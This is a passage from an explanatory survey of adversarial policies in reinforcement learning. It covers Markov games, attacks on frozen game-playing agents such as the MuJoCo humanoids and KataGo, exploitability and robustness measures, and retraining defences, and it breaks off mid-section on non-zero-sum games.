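# Training Game-Playing Agents to Resist Adversarial Opponents

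## What is an adversarial policy?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that is trained, usually by machine learning, to defeat one particular opponent, called the victim. The player that follows it, the adversary, makes only legal moves and need not be good at the game. Some adversarial policies lose to amateurs but win nearly every match against a strong victim. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with self-driving cars and automated trading in mind, two settings where software has to act among strangers who may profit from its mistakes. Earlier attacks, such as those in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), altered the pixels an agent received, whereas an adversary can influence what the victim observes only through its own moves.

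### Agents, policies and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The action also helps to determine the next state. The agent's policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Often the rule is partly random and assigns each action a probability. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network to favour choices that led to more reward over the whole run of play. Later rewards usually count for a little less. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

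The standard mathematical model of this process, the Markov decision process, has room for only one decision-maker. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that any second agent in such a model can only be part of the environment, with its behaviour fixed. (Attackers later turned that limitation to their advantage.) A contest between two agents that both choose, and may both learn, needs the wider model of a Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced in the 1950s. Gleave and colleagues write it as

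$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$$

with $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim. $S$ is the set of states, for example every possible position and speed of two wrestling robots. $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player. The transition function $T$ takes the current state and both players' actions and returns a probability for each possible next state. The reward functions $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ pay each player according to the state, the two actions and the state that follows. In a zero-sum game $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

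Much of the research keeps to zero-sum games because a victim's loss in them can't be explained by a willingness to cooperate. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) notes that in games where both sides can benefit, a victim may have learned to cooperate, and an attacker can exploit that. For example, even an optimal driver might give way to a pedestrian who deliberately steps into the road.

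Game theory defines good play in two ways. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each option with probability one third. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, while a player whose choices are predictable loses to an opponent who notices the pattern. In every two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy likewise secures the best result a player can guarantee against all possible opponents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games.

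### Self-play

Developers of game-playing agents rely heavily on self-play, in which an agent improves by playing copies or past versions of itself. Part of its appeal, as *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) explains, is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the learner gets better.

Training schemes differ in which past versions of an agent they use as opponents. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an agent that plays only its immediate predecessor can forget how to handle other styles of play. Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on humanoid robots trained to wrestle. In a tournament between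 agents from different schemes, those that had trained only against the newest version of their opponent won 25% of games, while those that had trained against versions from the newer half of the training history won 63%.

Even the simplest form of self-play can produce a very strong agent. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game only against its current self, for seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results show that the agent is strong against the people and programs on a public ladder, but not how it would fare against a program trained solely to beat it.

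### Freezing the victim

Suppose that an attacker can play against a finished agent whose policy no longer changes. In any given state the victim now responds with fixed probabilities, just as a pair of dice would, and for the attacker it has become part of the environment. The two-player game shrinks to a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$. The states and the adversary's actions stay as they were. Gleave and colleagues fold the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ into the other two parts:

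$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The last expression means that the victim's action $a_\nu$ is a random draw from its policy in state $s$. Averaging over that draw gives the probability of each next state $s'$:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

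Rock, paper, scissors provides a simple example. A victim might play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, then paper averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼ per round against this victim, while rock averages 0 and scissors −¼. An attacker who knows none of these probabilities can still try all three options and keep the one with the highest average score.

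In larger games too, the attacker may know every rule but not $T_\alpha$, because $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's policy, which the attacker doesn't know. It has to learn by playing, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms do.

Littman had already run a small test of this kind in 1994, with a football game on a grid of 20 squares. He trained one agent by a standard method, Q-learning, against another Q-learner. It won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written program. Littman then froze the agent and trained a challenger against it, and the agent won no games. It failed because Q-learning looks for policies without randomness, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Agents that he trained to maximise their worst-case result won 35% and 37.5% of games against their own challengers, where flawless play would have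 broken even.

### The humanoid experiments

A quarter of a century later, Gleave and colleagues attacked much more capable agents. Their victims were trained networks that Bansal and colleagues had released. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo, the last robot standing wins, and the game has one version with humanoids and one with four-legged "ant" bodies. Each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps.

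Each adversary started from random play and trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the timesteps used to train any victim. It learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a policy in small, capped steps. It received a positive reward for winning a game, a negative reward for losing or tying, and no other reward. Training one adversary took around eight hours on four processor cores.

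In You Shall Not Pass, a normal opponent won 47% of games against the runner, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which only needed to get past, fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and it also outperformed normal opponents against the median victim.

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner lost because it was reacting to the adversary's particular body position, not just because the opponent was unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues tested the runner against one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints, and both won less than 1% of games. A version of the runner that could not see the adversary won almost every time. Unfamiliarity is a more plausible explanation in Kick and Defend, where the same two kinds of opponent won as many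 as 30% to 50% of games.

The adversary was also rewarded slightly differently from the opponents the runner had trained against. Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker its full reward only if it was still standing at the end, and nothing if it had stopped the runner but lay on the floor. Gleave and colleagues counted any stop as a win. The runner's training opponents therefore had an incentive to stay on their feet that the adversary lacked, which may have left the runner short of practice against opponents on the ground. This only partly excuses the runner's failures, because its own penalty for not crossing the line was the same in either case.

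The attack worked less well in Sumo, where a player that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One humanoid victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. It did poorly against the ants, perhaps because an ant has fewer joints it can use to mislead its opponent.

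### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much the attacker needs to know about the victim. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual definitions from computer security. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the victim's inner workings and may only be able to watch it act. A white-box attacker knows everything about them, including every network weight. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge.

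The humanoid attack was black-box: the adversary could play the victim any number of times but had no access to its weights or activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to a decision). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) assumed grey-box access, meaning that the attacker can also feed the victim's network any input and read the output, but still can't see the weights. The attack needed this access because the adversary looks ahead before it moves, using the victim's network to predict the replies. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this much access. Papers don't use these labels consistently, however. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* uses "grey-box" for an attacker who can train against a fixed victim without inspecting its weights, which is close to what Gleave and colleagues called black-box.

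White-box access makes adversaries much faster to train. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let adversaries in a football video game observe the victim's activations at every step. After 5 million timesteps, these adversaries did as well as black-box adversaries after 50 million. Because outsiders mostly lack such access, Casper and colleagues regard the method chiefly as a way for developers to find flaws in their own agents before an attacker does.

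All these attacks assume a frozen victim. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes the assumption as common in this research and cites self-driving vehicles as the motivation. The assumption favours the attacker, because if the victim kept learning, $T_\alpha$ would shift while the adversary trained, and the problem would no longer be an ordinary single-agent one. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) notes that most of these studies also assume only two players and an attacker who sees the complete state of the game at every step.

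### Why the finding surprised researchers

In theory, nobody should have expected the victims to be unbeatable. Self-play cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium in finite training, as *SUB-PLAY* points out, and some opponent can always exploit a policy that falls short of equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that self-play had produced great successes in games against humans, and that these victims had trained by self-play specifically to be robust.

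There were decent grounds for that confidence. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. Practical self-play also searches for weaknesses, because when one copy finds a trick that beats the other, the other trains against it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that self-play would tend to find the easy exploits and make the victim immune to them, so any that remained might be very hard to find. Physical contests also look like games where players can be ranked by skill. A professional sumo wrestler reliably beats an amateur, and an opponent that cannot stay on its feet should rank last.

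The humanoid results contradicted the expectation that any remaining weaknesses would be subtle or take much effort to find. Superhuman agents can have such weaknesses too. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. Agents that perform similarly against ordinary opponents can also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to adversaries. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched against each other but scored 28 points apart against a learner trained to find a best response. The size of that gap is uncertain because each defence had only one run.

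An adversary's win rate is also only a lower bound on the victim's weakness. Another attacker with more training or a better method might win more often, and an attack may fail because of the attacker's own shortcomings.

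## How is resistance to the worst opponent measured?

The standard measure of worst-case performance in two-player zero-sum games is exploitability, the gap between the result an agent could have guaranteed itself and the result it gets against the strategy that does best against it. Researchers can calculate it exactly in small games. In larger ones they train an adversary and use its winnings as an estimate, which will be too low if the adversary misses a weakness. In Go, nearly every program would get the same exploitability score, so researchers also look at how much computing power an attack takes and whether it would have fooled a human.

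### Game value, exploitability and NashConv

Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the players' policies and $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's average result when the two meet. Player 2's result is $u_2 = -u_1$. The game value is the best average that player 1 can guarantee:

$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

In the first expression, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 replies with whatever hurts it most. In the second, player 2 commits first. The two are equal as long as both players may randomise, so revealing an optimal policy costs a player nothing. The exploitability of player 1's policy is the gap between the game value and its result against the worst opponent:

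$$e_1(\pi_1) = v_1 - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

Rock, paper, scissors has a value of 0, so a player's exploitability is the average amount they lose per game to the worst opponent. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because they lose that much on average to an opponent who always plays paper. Exploitability is 1 for a player who always picks rock and 0 for a player who picks each option a third of the time.

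Subtracting the agent's worst-case result from the game value matters when the rules favour one side. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of noughts and crosses in which the players can't see each other's marks, the first player's value is about 0.67. A second player who loses 0.67 per game to a best-responding opponent has therefore played perfectly, while one who loses 0.80 has an exploitability of 0.13.

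Most papers report a single figure for both seats. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. With $b(\pi_{-i})$ for player $i$'s best response to the other player's policy, that gain is

$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i(b(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)$$

The sum of the two gains is called NashConv. Since $u_1(\pi) + u_2(\pi) = 0$, the second terms cancel:

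$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = u_1(b(\pi_2), \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) = e_1(\pi_1) + e_2(\pi_2)$$

The exploitability of the pair is half of NashConv. If both players favour rock in the proportions above, NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25. A score of zero means that the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. The game value cancels out of the formula, so the score can be calculated without knowing it.

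### Why match results mislead

An equilibrium player doesn't necessarily exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock, paper, scissors, a long match between an equilibrium player and someone who always plays rock would end roughly level, even though the equilibrium player is the least exploitable player possible and the opponent is the most.

Results against other opponents can mislead too, because game-playing agents are often non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Timbers and colleagues found a case in Go with two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games through self-play and tree search. The versions differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. The first won 23.25% of its games against the second, so a developer going by match results would have kept the second. But the second was more vulnerable to an adversary trained against it,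 which won about 40% of games, compared with about 20% for an adversary trained against the first.

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. It compares agents that practised partly in a learned model of the game with agents that trained without one. Matches showed no difference between the two groups. Holeček and Lisý then trained opponents to exploit each agent and estimated an average NashConv of 0.17 with the learned model and 0.36 without it, although the ranges across training runs overlapped.

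Match results still provide some information. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ranked seven training methods by exploitability and by head-to-head play, and got similar patterns. But they consider match results unsatisfactory in large games, mainly because non-transitivity makes it hard to judge which agent is stronger. Researchers have also never agreed on a common set of opponents, so match results from different papers are not directly comparable. Timbers and colleagues, however, suggest that ordinary performance may deserve more weight if outsiders have too little access to an agent to probe it for weaknesses.

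### Calculating exploitability exactly

An exact calculation of the best response works backwards from the end of the game. In a card game, the best response can't depend on the opponent's hidden hand, so the calculation uses information states, each of which contains everything one player has seen and done so far. For each information state, the program weights each possible hidden hand by how likely the fixed policy was to reach that point with it. It then picks the action with the highest average result.

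Calculating exactly which strategy does best against an agent is quick in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game with 936 information states. In 2011 researchers did it for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has around $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$, far too many to go through.

Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers on training agents for games with hidden information. None computed exploitability exactly in a game with more than 24,576 information states, and most relied on Leduc. Rudolph and colleagues consider such small games a poor test because an agent does well in them by learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, while a large game requires sound play in situations the agent has never encountered.

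They released software that handles five games with between 6 million and 27 million information states each. One is Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of the board.

The software turns each policy into a list of numbers, $x$ for player 1 and $y$ for player 2. Each entry is the probability that a player makes all of its own moves in a particular sequence, assuming the rest of the game allows it. Player 1's average result is $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs. With player 2's policy fixed, $Ay$ gives the value of each of player 1's sequences, and a single backward pass through player 1's decisions finds the best response. $A$ is too large to store, so the software generates entries as needed and splits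 the work by opening moves. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. OpenSpiel, the standard software library in the field, ran out of memory on the same calculation on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

With this tool, Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods in 7,000 runs. Three general-purpose methods, including PPO, did at least as well as four methods built on game-theoretic ideas, and usually better. Earlier papers had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline. It may have performed poorly in those papers because of its settings, since the general-purpose methods did best with a much stronger incentive to randomise than the default in standard software. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that non-transitive match results had made good settings harder to find.

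Four of the five games are very similar, and every run stopped at 10 million steps, so the ranking of methods may not hold for other games or longer runs. The change in measurement is better supported, because when a program calculates the best response exactly, a low score can't result from a weak attacker.

Other researchers have since widened the range of test games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives exact exploitability figures for games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc, and reports a training method with over 15% lower exploitability than the methods it was compared with. For still larger games, it uses matches instead. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that the games in Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark require little exploration, and adds longer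 games in which rewards are harder to find but exploitability is still quick to compute.

### Training an approximate best response

Where an exact calculation is out of reach, researchers can train an opponent against the fixed agent and put its winnings in place of the true best response's:

$$\text{ApproxNashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i u_i(\text{ABR}_i(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) \le \text{NashConv}(\pi)$$

Here $\text{ABR}_i$ is the approximate best response playing in seat $i$. No opponent can do better than a true best response, so the estimate can be too low but, apart from sampling error, not too high.

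In 2016, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response, which estimates a poker agent's resistance to its worst opponent with little computation and no training. It uses the victim's policy to work out which cards the victim probably holds, searches a few moves ahead, and then estimates the rest of the hand with a simple rule of thumb. Its results depend heavily on which bet sizes the search considers. Against one fixed policy, they ranged from a loss of 867 to a gain of 46, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets).

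Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule of thumb with a neural network and the shallow search with a deeper one. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, begins each move by calculating the probability of each hand the victim may hold. For example, if the victim is equally likely to have a king or a jack, always raises with a king and raises one time in three with a jack, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a king after a raise is $1/(1 + \tfrac{1}{3}) = \tfrac{3}{4}$. ISMCTS-BR then draws a hand according to these probabilities and simulates the game from there.

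On its own turns in each simulation, the program favours moves that have done well so far, that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. On the victim's turns, it draws a move from the victim's actual policy. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the final result. The program records this estimate for every position along the path, then starts another simulation. Once it has used up its simulations, it chooses a move according to how often the search visited each option.

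The finished games then train the network to reduce the error

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - q^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the result that the network predicted and $z$ the actual result. The second term draws the network's move probabilities $p$ towards $q$, the share of visits that each move received in the search. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, to a degree set by the constant $c$. As the network improves, so does the search, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from. In Go, where nothing is hidden, there is no hand to guess, and the rest of the procedure resembles the one that Wang and colleagues later used against KataGo.

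Timbers and colleagues tested the method in games where they knew the right answer. Against a player that moved at random, it collected 98% of the best possible winnings in Leduc poker, 95% to 97% in small versions of Goofspiel and 90% in two-player limit hold'em. They also tested it against more sensible opponents, made by stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm after only ten iterations, and it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv in seven small games. Percentages become less meaningful as an opponent gets closer to equilibrium, because there is so little to win that even a tiny error is a large share of it.

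Timbers and colleagues compared their method with both local best response and the exact answer in limit hold'em, using three very simple victims. The table gives NashConv in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Victim's policy | ISMCTS-BR | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

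Local best response came out slightly ahead against the victim that always calls, because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour. It missed about a third of the available winnings against the random player.

The ranking of the methods changed again against a strong opponent. Slumbot is a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, and Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of its 2016 version. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response had earlier won 522 or 763 against the original, depending on the bet sizes it considered. When Lisý and Bowling allowed it only to check or call in the first two betting rounds, those figures rose to 4,020 and 3,763. With this restriction, which suited poker, the cruder method had won about three times as much as ISMCTS-BR.

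### What a failed attack proves

Slumbot was evidently far more exploitable than ISMCTS-BR alone would have suggested. The AlphaZero experiments show even more clearly how a test can underestimate exploitability. The adversaries that won 20% and 40% of games had trained from the start against AlphaZero at full strength, with 800 simulations per move. Timbers and colleagues then tried a curriculum in which the adversary first learned to beat AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then moved up through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to 800. It ended up winning around 90% of games. The earlier win rates had mostly reflected the limits of the attacker's training, and the apparent difference between the two AlphaZero versions may have too.

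A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the adversary was too weak, so researchers usually train several. For each seat in their larger games, Holeček and Lisý train ten PPO attackers from different random starting points, test each over 100,000 games and keep the best result. They warn that the figures should be compared only with others from the same attack budget. *NashPG* (2025) uses a newly initialised PPO attacker at each checkpoint of the agent's training, so that the attacker does not carry over what it learned against an earlier version.

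Another safeguard is to measure how much exploitability an attacker tends to miss. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a paper on takeover auctions, does this with policies whose exploitability can be calculated exactly, made by mixing an equilibrium strategy with random play in different proportions. In auctions too large for an exact calculation, the paper interprets an estimate of 0.000 as exploitability below the method's detection limit of about 0.01. That interpretation is reasonable if the attacker is as good in the large auctions as in the small ones, which nobody can check directly. The paper says that the estimate does not certify an equilibrium and that a guaranteed upper limit on exploitability is still an open problem.

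### Why exploitability says little about Go programs

Even an exact figure would be of little use for comparing Go programs. Go has no hidden information and, under the usual scoring, no draws, so the same colour always wins with perfect play. A program playing the other colour therefore loses every game to a best response, however well it plays. With the favoured colour, a program that always makes the same move in the same position also loses every game to a best response if it can be beaten even once, because the opponent can repeat the winning game.

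If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a deterministic program's exploitability, averaged over both colours, is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if the program never loses from a winning position against any opponent, and 1, the maximum, otherwise. A superhuman program with a single flaw therefore scores the same as a beginner who always makes the same replies. Some randomness in a program's moves allows scores in between, but a perfect opponent would presumably still beat any current program nearly every time.

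Scores can also bunch at the maximum in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of PSRO, a method that builds up a collection of best responses, on one of their Hex games. At least half of the resulting agents had an exploitability of 1, so the measure could not rank them.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc poker players with almost the same exploitability. One always folded and scored 1, while the other, an unfinished approximation of an equilibrium, scored 1.01. The adversary took longer to learn to exploit the second player, whose strategy was more complex.

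### Human and compute-based measures

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) proposes measures that can distinguish between imperfect programs. It defines a program as human-robust if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a competent human would have avoided. In the formal definition, an all-knowing observer watches the program play a given set of opponents and may hand over some of its decisions to a human "having ordinary skill in the art", a phrase from patent law. The program fails if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

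The definition lets the observer choose when to step in, because otherwise the human would have to foresee the program's blind spots. The word "consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons, such as a beginner's habit of capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to block some attacks. The definition must also specify the opponents, since someone could always invent one that resigns as soon as it detects human help.

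None of the KataGo versions that Tseng and colleagues tested was human-robust. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets the program to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then captures the ring. An amateur would avoid the loss almost every time by capturing the inner group first. One such loss is enough to show that a program is not human-robust, but showing that it is would require confidence about every opponent in the set.

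Training-compute robustness measures how much computing power an attacker needs. Take a policy $\pi$ that uses a fixed amount of computation $I$ per move, and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible ways to train an adversary. The robustness of $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \{\, C(\tau) : \pi_\tau \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1 - p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

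where $C(\tau)$ is the computation that training method $\tau$ uses and $\pi_\tau$ is the adversary it produces, which may use no more than $I$ per move. At the 10% level, for example, the adversary has to win 90% of games. Dividing by the computation that went into training $\pi$ gives relative training-compute robustness, which has no units.

Nobody can try every possible training method, so researchers can only put an upper limit on $R_p$. Any successful attack provides one, and so does ordinary training that produces a stronger program. Even without a known attack, relative robustness at the 50% level can't exceed 1, because an attacker could repeat the victim's own training and win half the games against it. If the attacker has the victim's weights, robustness at this level drops to zero, because copying the victim takes no training. Tseng and colleagues therefore concentrate on grey-box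 attackers, who don't have the weights.

Tseng and colleagues estimate that Wang and colleagues' adversary, which won 97% of games against KataGo, took about 10% as much compute to train as KataGo did. KataGo's relative robustness at the 3% level was therefore at most about 0.1. An equally successful attack that used less compute would lower that limit, but a failed attack would not change it.

Inference-compute robustness measures whether a program can avoid its mistakes by doing more computation per move. It is defined as how quickly the program's win rate against an adversary rises as that computation increases. For a set of adversaries, Tseng and colleagues use the one against which the win rate rises most slowly. For comparison, they match the program against a copy of itself whose computation per move stays fixed. If extra computation helps much less against the adversary than against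 the copy, the program lacks this kind of robustness.

The original KataGo did badly here too. At 4,096 visits (the number of positions it examines before each move), it lost 97% of games to the adversary, and at 10 million visits it still lost 72%.

A program can do well on this measure and badly on the others. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against a hardened version of KataGo won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits, but only 4% with 4,096. However, training the adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, and its strategy would not have fooled an amateur, so the program still lacked training-compute robustness and human robustness.

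## Does retraining against a discovered adversary work?

Retraining an agent against an adversary usually stops that adversary, but it may do little against the next one. Four studies published between 2019 and 2023 tried a single round of retraining, mostly in simulated robot games. Only the first then trained a new adversary against the retrained agent, and the new adversary won at least as often as the old one. The other three used stronger attacks and reported large gains, but measured them against opponents that existed before the retraining.

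### One round of defence

The method comes from image recognition, where adversarial training means training a classifier on images altered to fool it. Robotics researchers had also trained agents while an adversary pushed them or changed the friction of the floor. Gleave and colleagues applied the idea to opponents in 2019. They took the runner from You Shall Not Pass and the adversary that beat it without standing up, then reversed the roles of the attack by freezing the adversary's policy and continuing to train the runner against it.

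There were two versions of the retraining. In single training, the runner played the adversary in every game. In dual training, it played either the adversary or the normal opponent, chosen at random for each game. The other settings, including the length of training, were the same as in the original attack. A separate search for better settings made little difference.

Both versions worked against the old adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. The single-trained runner, however, forgot how to play against the normal opponent. The dual-trained runner kept most of its skill, although the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. (The paper elsewhere gives the two starting figures as 86% and 47%.)

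Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help in ordinary games but are easy for an adversary to manipulate. If so, a runner that learns to ignore those cues becomes less vulnerable to the adversary but slightly worse at the game. The runner that couldn't see its opponent is an extreme case. The adversary hardly ever beat it, but the normal opponent beat it 78% of the time.

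Gleave and colleagues then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. They also beat the original runner, so this weakness existed before the retraining and the first attack had missed it.

### Why the test needs a fresh adversary

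A fixed-attack evaluation tests a hardened victim against an adversary trained before the hardening. An adaptive evaluation trains a new adversary against the hardened victim, so the adversary can learn from the victim's current behaviour. Either test can make the victim look safer than it is, but the fixed one is much more likely to, because its adversary learned to exploit the victim's previous behaviour and retraining changed that behaviour specifically to beat it.

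In You Shall Not Pass, the retrained runners won about 90% of games against the old adversary but no more than about 13% against new ones. A developer who had tested only against the old adversary would have concluded that the defence worked.

Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in Go, with a defence that involved no retraining. Their first attack relied on KataGo passing its turn too early, so they added a rule that stopped it from passing while a move could still affect the result. The old adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When they trained a new adversary against the patched program, they found the cyclic attack, which won nearly every game.

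A fixed-attack evaluation is still useful when the victim fails it. It requires only a batch of games, while an adaptive evaluation requires a new training run for every victim. In the robot games, that run took only hours, so an adaptive evaluation was practical.

Practice still varies. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its learned attackers separately for each victim, although these attackers alter what the victim observes rather than play against it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies games with more than two parties, retrains victims against three adversaries with fixed policies.

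### Retraining against an attack on the victim's actions

The first follow-up was by Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversary learns to win and also to disrupt the victim's choices. At each step, two neural networks predict what the victim would observe and do next if the adversary changed its own action. The adversary then tries to maximise

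$$\lVert \hat{a}_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1$$

where $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's actual next action and observation, and $\hat{a}_\nu$ and $\hat{o}_\nu$ are the predicted ones. In other words, it looks for small changes in what the victim sees that cause large changes in what the victim does. A further calculation estimates how strongly the victim is reacting to the adversary at that moment, and adjusts the weight of this term accordingly.

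The attack won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 50% for Gleave and colleagues' method in the same tests. In a simulated game of Pong, it won 100%, compared with 90%. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for their method, rather than 50%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to starting conditions, since they averaged eight training runs while Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five.

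Wu and colleagues then retrained the victims only on games against the new adversary, as in single training. The retrained victims won more than 95% of games against it in both environments. Against a regular opponent, however, the retrained runner won only 16.3% of games on average, with individual runs between 6% and 25%, while a runner that has not been retrained wins slightly more than half. The retrained Pong player won 41.4% of its games against a regular opponent.

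Wu and colleagues suspected that mixing in games against regular opponents would prevent this loss, as dual training had already broadly shown. They did not attack the retrained victims again, so the 95% figure shows only that the victims learned to beat one particular adversary, not how they would do against a new adversary trained to beat them.

### Retraining when the game is not zero-sum

Much the same team next looked at games whose rewards don't cancel out. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies, an agent in training also earns rewards for gathering resources and killing enemy units. An adversary can collect these without harming its opponent. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximise the gap between its own expected reward and the victim's:

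$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \left( V_\alpha - V_\nu \right)$$

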